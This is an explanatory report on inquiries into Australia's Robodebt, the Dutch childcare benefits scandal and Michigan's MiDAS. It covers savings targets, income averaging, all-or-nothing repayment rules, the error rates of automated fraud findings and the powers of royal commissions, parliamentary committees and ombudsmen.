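# What official inquiries into automated welfare enforcement found, and what it means for overseeing AI in government

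## The schemes and the inquiries that examined them

Automated welfare enforcement uses software to find people who may have received more in benefits than the law allowed, and to recover the money or penalise them. In the 2010s, agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan used it to pursue large numbers of people who owed nothing, or whose debts nobody had proved. Courts, parliaments, ombudsmen and a royal commission later worked out how this had happened.

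Automated decision-making means using software to make an official decision about a person, or to settle it in practice while an official formally signs. It need not involve artificial intelligence. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed formula and no machine learning. The software averaged a person's income across the fortnights of a longer period and treated the average as what the person had earned in each. The Dutch tax authorities used a machine-learning model to choose whose claims to check.

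A false positive is someone whom an agency flags or penalises despite having done nothing wrong. Discretion is a legal power to decide a case on its circumstances where the law does not dictate one outcome. An official needs discretion to overlook an honest mistake on a form. An appeal is a challenge to a decision before a separate reviewer, tribunal or court.

### Three schemes

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The Department of Human Services averaged income figures from the tax office and compared the result with what each benefit recipient had reported at the time. Recipients had to explain any difference or receive a debt. The government asserted at least A$1.763 billion of these debts against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of the resulting class action in *Prygodicz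 v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). During the case, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging. In 2020 it decided to cancel them.

The class action settled twice, and Justice Bernard Murphy approved the first settlement in June 2021. It provided A$112 million on top of the refunds, roughly in place of interest on money the government should never have held. Murphy thought that ministers and senior officials ought to have seen the flaw in averaging, but he saw little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful, and he thought a "stuff-up" was a more likely explanation than a conspiracy. A royal commission, which sat from August 2022 to July 2023, then uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two class members used those documents to seek a late appeal against the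 2021 settlement. They argued that certain senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was, a central element of the civil wrong of misfeasance in public office.

The government settled before the appeal was heard. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced a further A$475 million in compensation in September 2025. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Jonathan Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026 and set aside the 2021 orders. With legal and administrative costs, the new settlement totals up to A$548.5 million. No court has tried the misfeasance claim, though Beach called the scheme a fiasco and thought the claim was especially strong from 2017 on.

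About 125,000 people registered for a share of the settlement, as SBS News reported in *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). An even split would give each of them A$3,800, before a litigation funder takes A$35 million. Instead, claimants choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment that may bring more. The fixed payments should arrive by March 2027 and the assessed ones from mid-2028, according to *New robodebt class action settlement* by Services Australia, the agency that now runs the payments system.

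How many people Robodebt wronged depends on what one counts. The government has spoken of more than 500,000 victims, for example in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The class in the 2021 case had about 648,000 members, but for some 202,000 of them officials had used evidence such as payslips and bank statements, with no averaging in the final figure. Some unlawful debts also turned out to be money people did owe. Beach described class members who owed as much as the government had taken from them, or more, once officials recalculated their debts without averaging. The safest claim about the 433,000 is that the government demanded money it had not shown they owed. The court never had to decide how many of them were false positives in the strict sense.

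SBS News put the scheme's cost at more than A$2.4 billion, which matches the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements (A$1,763 million + A$112 million + A$548.5 million). But roughly A$1 billion of that is money the government demanded and never collected.

The Dutch scandal concerns the childcare allowance, a means-tested payment that the Tax and Customs Administration makes to parents. From about 2009, policy focused less on paying the allowance and more on catching fraud. Officials stopped payments to whole groups of parents under suspicion and reclaimed what they had already received. Under an "all or nothing" rule, a parent who had made an error could have to repay everything. The main account of what ministers knew is *Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives of the States General, 2020), which a committee of the lower house of parliament delivered in December 2020.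 Afterwards the whole Dutch government stepped down. Bill Shorten (2021), then an Australian opposition politician, contrasted this with Australia, where the prime minister had not sanctioned any minister over Robodebt.

NPO Radio 1 reported in *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* that the budget for redress in the Netherlands is approaching €12 billion, that thousands of objections are still open, and that the responsible state secretary hopes to finish by the end of 2027. In November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is also liable for harm to the children of one victim. Three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), raised the ruling with the government in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

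The number of victims is in dispute. Seven people close to the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each of them €30,000 or more, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). By that account, senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings about the errors, and help for the real victims was delayed as a result. The number of compensated parents is therefore a poor measure of how many the tax authorities harmed.

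Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013 and let it issue fraud determinations by itself until August 2015. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and when the state re-examined some of them it found 93 per cent to be wrong, as Michigan Public reported in *State review*. This overturn rate, the share of examined decisions that a later reviewer reverses, describes only the cases the state re-examined. Applied to all 53,633, it would mean nearly 50,000 false accusations, which is a fair estimate only if the re-examined cases resembled the rest. By the end of 2016 the state had repaid US$5.4 million. Meanwhile, the fund that receives penalties and interest from people accused of fraud had grown from a little over US$3 million in 2011 to about US$155 million.

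| | Robodebt (Australia) | Childcare benefits scandal (Netherlands) | MiDAS (Michigan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2015 to November 2019 | Fraud drive from about 2009; the 2020 inquiry covered 2013 to 2019 | October 2013 to August 2015 |
| Technique | Fixed averaging formula | Group-wide fraud action under rigid law, plus a risk model that learned from data | Fully automated fraud determinations |
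| People affected | About 433,000 with averaged debts | Disputed; at least 20,000 recognised victims reportedly did not qualify | 53,633 cases flagged; 93% of those re-examined were wrong |
| Money | A$1.763 billion claimed, A$751 million collected | Repayment in full; one demand was for €125,000 | Penalty fund of about US$155 million in 2016 |
| How it ended | Government conceded it had no legal basis and cancelled the debts | Government stepped down | Staff took over all fraud determinations |
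| Redress | Refunds, A$112 million (2021), up to A$548.5 million (2026) | Budget nearing €12 billion | US$5.4 million repaid by the end of 2016 |

Australia has used another automated welfare enforcement scheme, the Targeted Compliance Framework, since 2018. It gives job seekers demerits and payment penalties.

### What each kind of inquiry can do

A royal commission has the strongest powers of any body that examined these schemes. Australia's Governor-General appoints one to investigate a stated matter. Under the *Royal Commissions Act 1902* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel compilation, 2026), its members can summon witnesses, take evidence on oath, and demand documents or written statements. Anyone who refuses without a reasonable excuse risks two years in prison. The Act also restricts the use of witnesses' statements as evidence against them, so they have less reason to withhold information.

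Catherine Holmes, who led the Robodebt commission, used these powers to issue 200 notices to give information and 180 to produce documents. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported that the government handed over more than 958,000 documents and that 115 witnesses gave evidence in 303 hours of hearings. The budget was about A$30 million, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a briefing from APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

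A royal commission cannot convict anyone, but it can pass evidence to the police and other bodies. Its recommendations do not bind the government, as the law firm Lander & Rogers explains. Holmes made 57 recommendations and placed her referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter.

Members of a legislature run parliamentary inquiries, so they may be examining laws that they or their colleagues passed. The Dutch House of Representatives held two such inquiries. The 2020 committee heard witnesses under oath, but the House gave it less than six months and limited its brief to the conduct of ministers and the most senior officials. The brief left out junior officials and the use of nationality in risk profiles. It also left out the role of the House itself, though the committee was to mention that role where it had been prominent.

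The committee nevertheless criticised cabinet and parliament for passing a highly inflexible law with no hardship clause, which left officials little discretion. It also found that the administrative courts had for years applied the law more ruthlessly than its text required.

A second committee, with a wider brief, went further in its February 2024 report. It concluded that members of parliament had actively contributed to the tough fraud policy and had failed to prevent suffering, according to the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*. There was an election during the inquiry, and only three of the committee's original eight members completed the work. A parliamentary inquiry can therefore examine the legislature, but the legislature decides how closely it does so.

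Such committees also depend on what ministries send them. The 2020 Dutch committee complained that information arrived slowly and was sometimes incomplete. In Australia, a Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice* (Parliament of Australia, 2022), devoted a section to "the deliberate withholding of information" and called for a royal commission. The commission, led by Holmes, began work three months later.

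An ombudsman investigates how officials have treated people, usually after complaints, and makes recommendations. The Dutch National Ombudsman reported on the childcare allowance in August 2017 and found that the tax authorities had put several hundred families in an impossible position. The authorities treated this as an isolated case. An auditor checks a sample of files or transactions against the rules, and so can find problems affecting people who never complained. In March 2020 the Dutch government's internal audit service and an advisory committee published reports showing that the problems extended well beyond the families in the ombudsman's report.

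Both kinds of body need cooperation from the agency under investigation, and the law does not always secure it. Holmes's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a statutory duty on department heads and their staff to use their best endeavours to assist Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, and a further power for the Ombudsman to obtain information. This suggests that the office had been relying a good deal on voluntary cooperation.

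### How far the evidence goes

These three schemes were investigated because they became scandals, so they don't show how often automated enforcement goes wrong. A feature found in every failed scheme may also be just as common in schemes that harmed nobody, and it is hard to call that feature a cause without examining those schemes too. The inquiries are much better evidence of how the schemes failed, including who knew what, which check should have caught the error, and why it didn't.

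Some of these inquiries' findings are firmer than others. Witnesses had careers and reputations to protect, and in the Robodebt case they also faced possible prosecution. According to the summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, Holmes found so little direct evidence of what had happened that she built much of the account from emails, briefs and other documents. That is probably a strength, since people wrote them before they knew that anyone would investigate. But documents are better evidence of what an official received than of what the official understood. Beach treated the commission's report as "hearsay and opinion", which a judge may use when approving a settlement, and expected that a trial would have depended largely on the states of mind of individual public servants.

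Politics also helps explain why Robodebt got a royal commission. Labor had made the commission an election promise, and the scheme was run by the government Labor replaced. This doesn't make the findings wrong, since that government had itself conceded the central legal point years earlier.

Finally, no scheme had a control group. Before Robodebt, Australian officials matched tax data with benefit records, and staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand. The new plan called for 866,857 reviews covering three financial years. Holmes's overview, which the Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report* (2023), identifies five changes that came in together. Officials could now act on tax data that neither employer nor recipient had confirmed. Recipients had to disprove the debt, averaging became automatic, most of the process moved online with as little staff involvement as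 possible, and the reviews reached back about five years. Any of these changes could have done harm without the others, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from that of, say, asking people for payslips from five years ago. The department ran a pilot and a manual version in 2015, which might have helped separate these effects, but it launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating either.

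## How savings and fraud targets became the objective

Robodebt and the Dutch fraud drive were built to deliver a sum of money and judged on whether they did. Ministers committed to that sum before anyone knew how often the accusations would be right.

### Robodebt's budget savings

The idea for Robodebt came from the compliance branch of the Department of Human Services, whose staff were under growing pressure in 2014 to review more people. Holmes found that the main driver was a general belief that welfare, and compliance work in particular, was a good place to find savings, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. In June 2014 the branch proposed using averaged tax data to work out what people had been entitled to. That year the department also compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95 per cent of the averaged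 debts were different amounts.

The savings became a political commitment over the next few months. Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services in December 2014. By 22 January 2015 he had told the public and the heads of the two welfare departments that he meant to find budget savings in his portfolio. On 20 February he signed off on a brief containing the proposal, and on 25 March the proposal went to the cabinet committee that reviews spending.

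The version that reached the committee promised savings but did not mention averaging. It also stated that how officials assessed income would not change, although lawyers in the other welfare department had warned against averaging. Holmes concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, knew the document was misleading and stayed silent, knowing that Morrison wanted the proposal and that the government could not get the promised savings without averaging. The savings figure now effectively determined the method, because anyone who wanted to drop averaging would have had to tell ministers that much of the promised savings would be lost.

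The estimate depended on how many debts the reviews would produce and how large the average debt would be. Officials overestimated both. They seem to have reasoned that hundreds of thousands of mismatches between tax and benefit records must mean a great many debts to collect. But a mismatch does not necessarily mean an overpayment, as Holmes pointed out in a passage included in *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a collection by the lobby group Self Employed Australia. Staff had also already reviewed the most suspicious files for each year and had probably found most of the overpayments there, so the remaining files were less promising.

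The savings also required cheap reviews, so the plan moved nearly all of the work online. The move online failed, and the department had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

In the 2015 pilot, about 60 per cent of people did not answer the department's letters, far more than the budget costing had assumed. This should have raised concerns about accuracy, because the department would average the income of people who did not reply, and Holmes thought the resulting debts were probably inaccurate. But an uncontested debt counted towards the savings total like any other, and it took less staff time.

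Once the scheme was running, the people in charge measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved. Throughout 2016 the minister received reports of record numbers of reviews, with nothing about staff concerns or system faults. In December the government approved an expansion whose expected savings contributed significantly to its plan for a balanced budget. Holmes concluded that the focus on savings and numbers meant stopping the scheme was never an option.

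Published figures for the expected savings vary. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt* gives A$1.7 billion over five years, while Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* gives A$1.5 billion for the package of measures that included the scheme. According to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*, the commission put the planned savings at A$4.7 billion and the actual savings at A$406 million, less than a tenth of the plan. The A$4.7 billion probably includes the later expansions, which added five financial years to the original three.

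The scheme also cost more than it saved. Bill Shorten, by 2023 the minister responsible for government services, read out the commission's estimate in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The Commonwealth spent about A$971.4 million on setting up, running, suspending and winding back the scheme, for a net cost of about A$565.2 million after subtracting the estimated savings. The 2023 estimate predates the 2026 settlement, which would bring the net cost to roughly A$1.1 billion, and it excludes recipients' own losses.

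The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme described the "unreality" of the projected savings. It recommended that the welfare departments record the assumptions and data behind any such estimate and give them to the finance department to test. The Australian Government accepted this, at least in principle. The recommendation suggests that in 2015 the finance department agreed to savings estimates it had no good way to check.

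### The Dutch fraud target

The Dutch target came from an election manifesto. In 2010 the CPB, the government's economic forecasting bureau, estimated that the benefit-fraud measures in the manifesto of the PVV, a right-wing populist party, would bring in €180 million. The new coalition put the same amount in its governing agreement without deciding how to raise it. The second parliamentary committee traced the calculation in its full report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law"; Tweede Kamer [House of Representatives], 2024).

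The CPB took 29,180 recorded cases of welfare fraud and 27,000 recorded violations in unemployment, disability and sickness insurance. It multiplied the total by €3,200, the average benefit over three months:

(29,180 + 27,000) × €3,200 ≈ €180 million

The multiplication is correct, but the 29,180 cases were alleged frauds that municipalities had investigated and registered. The statistics also counted any failure to report information as fraud. The national statistics office held that these records could not show how much welfare fraud there was.

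In October 2010, officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs doubted that the government could save €180 million even under "draconian" penalties. The head of enforcement, Rob Krug, showed the minister, Henk Kamp, better-founded figures with much lower proceeds. Krug also testified that at least half of the money could never have appeared in the ministry's budget, because the state pays unemployment benefit out of insurance premiums. Kamp kept the target. He told the committee that a minister has to carry out the coalition agreement, and that the €180 million usefully put pressure on everyone to produce a good law quickly.

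In spring 2011 the tax authorities estimated that fighting fraud in childcare allowance could yield €10 million a year. The government needed €25 million from the allowance to reach its overall target of €180 million. Under pressure from the finance ministry and the prime minister's ministry, the Ministry of Social Affairs raised the estimate to €25 million without any new evidence about fraud.

In spring 2013 the media exposed the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a gang had used fake addresses to collect Dutch housing and healthcare benefits. Frans Weekers, the state secretary responsible for the tax authorities, told benefits staff in person that enough was enough. In June the cabinet set up an anti-fraud committee under Prime Minister Mark Rutte, which confirmed that each new anti-fraud measure should have a business case, according to the 2020 report of the House of Representatives of the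 States General.

The business case required the benefits department's enforcement to pay for itself. The department received €25 million a year for extra checks, which was separate from the 2011 savings target of the same amount. A further €8 million a year went to the population register and a government IT agency. The ministries that fund childcare allowance and housing benefit each paid half of the total, and they expected at least as much back in benefits no longer paid out. About 100 new staff in four teams did the checks, mostly on applications that a risk model had selected. From 2014 to 2018, the department had to report its proceeds to the ministries.

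The teams found little fraud but still had to earn back their cost, so they turned to ordinary errors, especially in applications marked as high-risk. In September 2018, when it was clear that the department would miss its €25 million target, its managers ordered 2,000 extra checks. They chose people who received more than €20,000 a year in benefits, because stopping those claims contributed the most to the target. Under the system's rules, the largest benefits went to people with low incomes.

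To carry out 1,000 of these checks, managers took staff from the unit that handled objections. In December they postponed 1,950 objections by six weeks. The delay also helped that year's figures, because any repayment demand found to be wrongful would not be reversed until the following year. Monique Van de Bospoort, who managed the teams, testified that the management already wanted to get rid of the business case but expected an easier conversation with the ministries if it first met that year's target.

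When the department suspected a childcare organisation of fraud, it could stop the allowances of all the parents who used it. Senior officials described this as an "80% wrong/20% correct" approach because they assumed that about one parent in five would be innocent. The 2020 committee found no figures to support the ratio. In 2015 the top officials noted that they should raise the "dilemma" of the 20 per cent with politicians. The item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared, and the committee found no record of what had happened to it.

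### Michigan's penalty fund

In Michigan, the money came from penalties. While MiDAS was deciding cases by itself, the state's Employment Security Act allowed a penalty of up to four times the amount a person had wrongly obtained, plus interest. A fraud finding involving US$1,000 in benefits could therefore lead to a demand for more than US$5,000, most of which the state had never paid out. The penalties and interest went into the state's penalty fund, which grew about fiftyfold between 2011 and 2016.

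The fund shows that the state had a financial incentive to accuse people, because a false accusation that went unchallenged brought in as much as a true one. By the end of 2016, the state had repaid a sum equal to only about 3.5 per cent of the fund. The fund's growth doesn't show that anyone gave MiDAS a revenue target, and some of it may predate the system, which started only in October 2013. The evidence of intent is much weaker than in Australia or the Netherlands.

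### What the savings figures left out

Early in 2017 the department revealed that about 80 per cent of its initial Robodebt letters from the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt. This looked like a measure of accuracy, but it didn't measure how many of the debts were right, because the 80 per cent included letters that ended in a wrong debt. Critics called the result a 20 per cent error rate, which the department denied, but they probably understated the errors.

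A simple model makes clear why this matters. Let *s* be the money recovered in a case and *c* the cost of running it. An agency that counts only these two things will report savings per case of

*s* − *c*

Now let *e* be the share of cases that are wrong, and *k* the cost of each wrong case, including disputes, compensation and the harm to the person. In a wrong case the government has to give the money back, so only the share 1 − *e* brings a real recovery. The true savings per case are

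(1 − *e*)*s* − *c* − *ek*

Setting this to zero gives *s* − *c* = *e*(*s* + *k*), so the scheme breaks even when

*e* = (*s* − *c*) / (*s* + *k*)

Suppose *s* is 2,000, close to the roughly A$1,970 per person that the Australian government collected from people who paid averaged debts. Suppose also, for illustration, that *c* is 500 and *k* is 3,000. The break-even error rate is then 1,500 / 5,000, or 30 per cent, but the agency will report savings of 1,500 per case whatever the error rate is.

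| Share of cases wrong (*e*) | Where the share comes from | Reported savings per case | True savings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No errors | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 20% | Dutch officials' unsupported assumption | 1,500 | 500 |
| 30% | Break-even point | 1,500 | 0 |
| 60% | Robodebt pilot, people who did not reply | 1,500 | −1,500 |
| 93% | Michigan, re-examined fraud findings | 1,500 | −3,150 |

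These percentages measure different things, so the table can't be used to work out what any scheme gained or lost per case. The model also leaves out debts that are partly right. But the table does show how much the result depends on *e*. On these numbers, the Dutch approach would have made money if the officials' guess of 20 per cent had been right, but lost 500 per case at 40 per cent. The officials had no data to show which figure was closer.

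The break-even point is also sensitive to *k*. The Dutch state later paid each recognised victim at least €30,000. With *k* at 30,000 and the other numbers unchanged, the scheme loses money once more than about 5 per cent of cases are wrong. Dutch repayment demands were often far larger than 2,000, which would raise that percentage. Penalties like Michigan's raise *s*, but they also raise *k*, because a false demand for five times the money presumably does more harm. They therefore raise the break-even error rate much less than the rise in *s* alone would suggest.

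An agency that counts only *s* − *c* will also tend to reject the checks that would help it most. Suppose 40 per cent of cases are wrong, and that asking employers for payslips would cost another 200 per case and cut that share to 10 per cent. The agency would see the check as a waste because reported savings per case would fall from 1,500 to 1,300, even though true savings would rise from −500 to 800. The reported total would probably fall even further, because the payslips would also remove many debts.

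Budget concerns also played a part in a Dutch decision on benefit fines. In November 2014 a court ruled that fines had to be proportionate to the offence. The UWV, the agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits, wanted to revise every fine it had issued under the stricter law since January 2013. It estimated that this would cost about €10 million and involve some €40 million in fines. The minister, Lodewijk Asscher, declined to revise them all. According to ministry documents, this was because the law did not require it, it would set a precedent, and it would cause a budget shortfall.

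### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The measure was useful because it tended to track something people cared about. When people's funding or reputation depends on the number, they find ways to raise it without improving what it was meant to track.

Before Robodebt, the department raised a debt only after a compliance officer had examined the person's file and, if necessary, asked the employer. The total value of debts was therefore a reasonable guide to how much the department had overpaid. Then the total became the goal, and the department adopted a method that could produce debts without that evidence. The total could now rise even if nobody had been overpaid. Officials could still report it as savings, and a minister could not tell from the total alone that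 it had become a less reliable guide to overpayments.

Preventing fraud also made it harder for Dutch agencies to meet the targets in their business cases. The UWV's business case put expected net proceeds at €43 million. When the agency's computers began to take changes in income directly from payroll records, claimants could hardly misreport their earnings any more. This prevented fraud but made the target harder to reach. In 2020 a state secretary explained to parliament that the benefits department had the same problem, because its measured proceeds fell as officials prevented more incorrect applications at the start. Hans van der Vlist, head of the Dutch fiscal investigation service, called it a "completely perverse incentive" to withdraw an agency's money because its checks had worked.

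This can happen without anyone cheating. The advisory committee on benefits administration, under the former minister Piet Hein Donner, compared the Dutch arrangement to an official who has to top up his salary from the fines he imposes. Such an official would be corrupt, and the committee wrote in 2020 that in an agency the arrangement leads to a form of "moral corruption", because the whole organisation acquires an interest in cutting as many benefits as possible. In its English summary, the House of Representatives of the States General's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) described the business cases as an incentive to look for more fraud "even where none existed".

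The €180 million was a bad estimate from the start, and ministers refused to give it up. Goodhart's law doesn't fully explain this case, because it applies to measures that were decent to begin with.

### The case for recovering overpayments

People do receive benefits they are not entitled to, as the Bulgarian gang did, and a government that never asked for the money back would be failing taxpayers and, arguably, other claimants. For years the Dutch benefits department had paid first and checked later, sometimes five years later. This invited fraud and left honest parents with large, unexpected corrections. Better checks at the start could have reduced both problems.

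None of the inquiries disputed that governments may act against fraud and recover debts. The 2020 Dutch committee said a legitimate benefits system has to prevent and tackle fraud. The 2024 committee recommended that the government combat genuine fraud while being wary of excesses. Holmes accepted that averaging income could be a proper way to calculate a debt if other evidence, such as the recipient's confirmation, showed that the income had been regular. But Holmes also found that there was very little welfare fraud, and blamed politicians for giving the public the opposite impression.

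Financial estimates have some merit too, since enforcement costs money and a finance ministry is right to ask what it will get in return. Holmes assumed that departments would keep estimating savings, and asked only that they show how they calculated them. The Dutch inquiries objected more specifically to hard targets. Both Donner's committee and the 2020 parliamentary committee concluded that these targets, in a department that had to earn back its funding, had created a perverse incentive to tighten checks.

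Kamp was right that a fixed sum forces officials to get on with the job, but it also made time spent fixing the resulting fraud law look like a loss. Daniëlle Schiet, the official who led the law's introduction, testified that every delay cost money. After the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, severely criticised the law, it was postponed by six months, which left a gap of about €50 million that the ministry had to fill from its own budget.

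The model above leaves out deterrence. If each case also prevented 500 in fraud by other people, the break-even error rate would rise from 30 to 40 per cent. An agency would still need to know its own error rate to tell whether it was above or below that level.

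## How incomplete data became debts and fraud findings

Each of these systems used records that lacked information needed for its decisions. Australia's tax data showed what people had earned in a year but not in which fortnights, and Michigan's fraud software could not read some of the documents claimants had sent in. An agency can look for the missing information, or it can assume an answer and require the recipient to disprove it. The second approach reverses the burden of proof, because the agency has not proved the debt or accusation.

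### Averaging in Robodebt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight, but Robodebt used income figures for a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people whom Holmes had referred to that body, describes how the software got from one to the other. It divided the year's employment income by the number of fortnights:

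averaged fortnightly income = annual income / 26

If a person's average fortnightly income was higher than the income they had reported for a fortnight, and they couldn't explain the difference, they received a demand to repay the benefit they would have lost if they had actually earned the average.

Take someone who spends 13 fortnights on benefit earning nothing, then finds a job and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. The tax office records A$26,000, and the average comes to A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those without work. Assume, for illustration, a benefit of A$600 a fortnight, a free area of A$100 (what a person may earn before the benefit falls) and a taper of 50 per cent (the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above that). The software would then conclude that the department had overpaid, in each fortnight on benefit, by

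(1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = 450

Over 13 fortnights the debt comes to A$5,850. The person reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

A person who did cheat might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year while on benefit, reported none of it, and had no income in the other half. Those earnings would have reduced the benefit to zero, so the person would owe all 13 payments received while working, or A$7,800.

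| | Worked after leaving benefit | Hid work while on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Earned per fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Earned per fortnight off benefit | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Tax office total for the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Debt according to averaging | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| True debt | Nil | A$7,800 |

The formula uses only the yearly total, so it doesn't distinguish between these two people. It calculates a debt the first person doesn't owe and lets the second keep A$1,950.

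In practice, the department often averaged income over a shorter period. According to a passage of Holmes's report reposted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), this was often the period of employment the employer reported, and the system had some rules meant to allow for people's varied circumstances. In the example, a correct start date from the employer would have prevented the false debt, because A$26,000 over 13 fortnights is A$2,000 for each fortnight worked and nothing before. But correct dates did not help a casual worker who stayed with one employer all year and claimed benefit only in the quiet months. The employer would correctly report twelve months of employment, and the software would spread the pay from the busy months over the quiet ones.

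Income averaging also disadvantaged students. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the royal commission, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Australia's tax year runs from July to June, so a student who finishes in November and then starts work has a year much like the one in the first example.

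The department also averaged the income of people who agreed with the tax office's figure. But a person could agree that they had earned A$26,000 in the year without agreeing that they had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight.

Holmes concluded that the method did not calculate income as the Social Security Act required. The report's preface, which the Tasmanian Times reprinted, calls averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable".

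### Questionnaires and lost files in MiDAS

MiDAS went further than Robodebt by deciding that people had committed fraud, which requires intent. Michigan has not made the exact process public, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020). Much of what outsiders know comes from court cases and claimants' lawyers.

The agency wanted MiDAS to decide as many parts of a claim as possible. The software used logic trees, which are fixed sequences of if-then rules, according to a summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeal ruling by the Sixth Circuit. In Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess*, Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a project for unemployed workers, said claimants had to pick from ready-made answers, with no real room to explain their situation. Employers, whose taxes largely fund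 the system, filled in a separate questionnaire. If the two sets of answers differed, Gray said, MiDAS attributed any fraud to the claimant.

In its response to a later audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) explained that MiDAS was also programmed to allow it to stop benefit payments when it received conflicting information about a material fact.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a second questionnaire, which included a yes-or-no question about whether they had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits. The notice did not explain why the system had flagged them for possible fraud, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Claimants alleged in their lawsuit, as quoted in a 2019 appeal ruling (*912 F.3d 887*), that answering "yes" to any question or failing to reply within ten calendar days led to an automatic finding that the person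 had knowingly misled the agency. The summary of the 2023 ruling likewise says that an unreturned questionnaire or certain multiple-choice answers led to a fraud finding.

Many people had little chance to reply. The questionnaires went to accounts on the agency's website, and the district court noted that in some cases the system failed to send them. MiDAS also reviewed claims from the six years before it started, so questionnaires went to people whose benefits had ended and who had no reason to log in. Gray said the debt went to collection unless the person appealed within 30 days of a fraud notice. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages.

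In some cases the claimant had already given the agency the relevant facts. The Detroit Free Press obtained internal records and appeal decisions suggesting that some data from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe had been lost or corrupted during the transfer to MiDAS. The newspaper's 2017 article, published in Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, describes several cases. Robert Kester had correctly reported quitting a job in August 2013, less than two months before MiDAS began. The agency still accused Kester of fraud, which makes little sense if the software had that report. Nathan Gazza faxed in a form, but it went to a separate archive of scanned documents that MiDAS could not read. Judges threw out the findings against both claimants.

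The transfer to the new system could even create the overpayment. Gregory Saltzman opened a new claim in October 2013 without registering for work, which the rules required. The system did not detect this and paid benefits until February 2014, and the agency then accused him of fraud. The judge pointed out that failing to register does not improve anyone's chances of getting benefits.

The agency neither confirmed nor denied a fault in the data transfer, and Government Technology could not establish exactly which records any fault had affected. The individual cases are convincing, but they don't show how much of the 93 per cent error rate came from lost data and how much from the rule about silence. A state audit in April 2016 supported the general criticism. It concluded that the agency needed to get more information before finding fraud and to explain its accusations better, as FOX 17's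 *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported.

MiDAS reportedly also used a form of income averaging, spreading a worker's quarterly wages evenly over 13 weeks. Someone who claimed benefits for six weeks and then worked for seven would seem to have earned wages while claiming. There is much less evidence for this than for the questionnaires, and it is unclear how many fraud findings the averaging produced.

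### The Dutch all-or-nothing rule

In the Netherlands the gap was often a small unpaid sum or a detail missing from a contract. Parents received childcare allowance in advance and had to prove afterwards what they had spent. Professor Zijlstra analysed the relevant rulings in a paper for the 2020 committee, which the House of Representatives of the States General published with its report. The reasoning that led to a demand for a full year's allowance went roughly as follows:

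1. A parent must prove that they had childcare costs, and how high these were.
2. If a document is missing, wrong or incomplete, even in a minor way, officials may revise the allowance.
3. A parent who cannot prove that they paid the full cost has no right to any allowance for that year.
4. The whole advance is therefore an overpayment, and the law makes the parent liable for the full amount.
5. Officials have no power to waive or reduce the demand.

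The law did not clearly require officials to deny the whole allowance to parents who had paid only part of their childcare costs. It based the amount of the allowance on the parent's means and the cost of childcare. The tax authorities, and the Council of State acting as the highest court for benefit cases, took this to mean that a parent had to have paid all the costs to qualify. In June 2016 the court stated explicitly that officials could not take into account what a parent had provably paid. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the same law permitted an allowance based on the part the parent had paid. On that reading, a parent held liable for "the full amount" of an overpayment might owe only a small correction.

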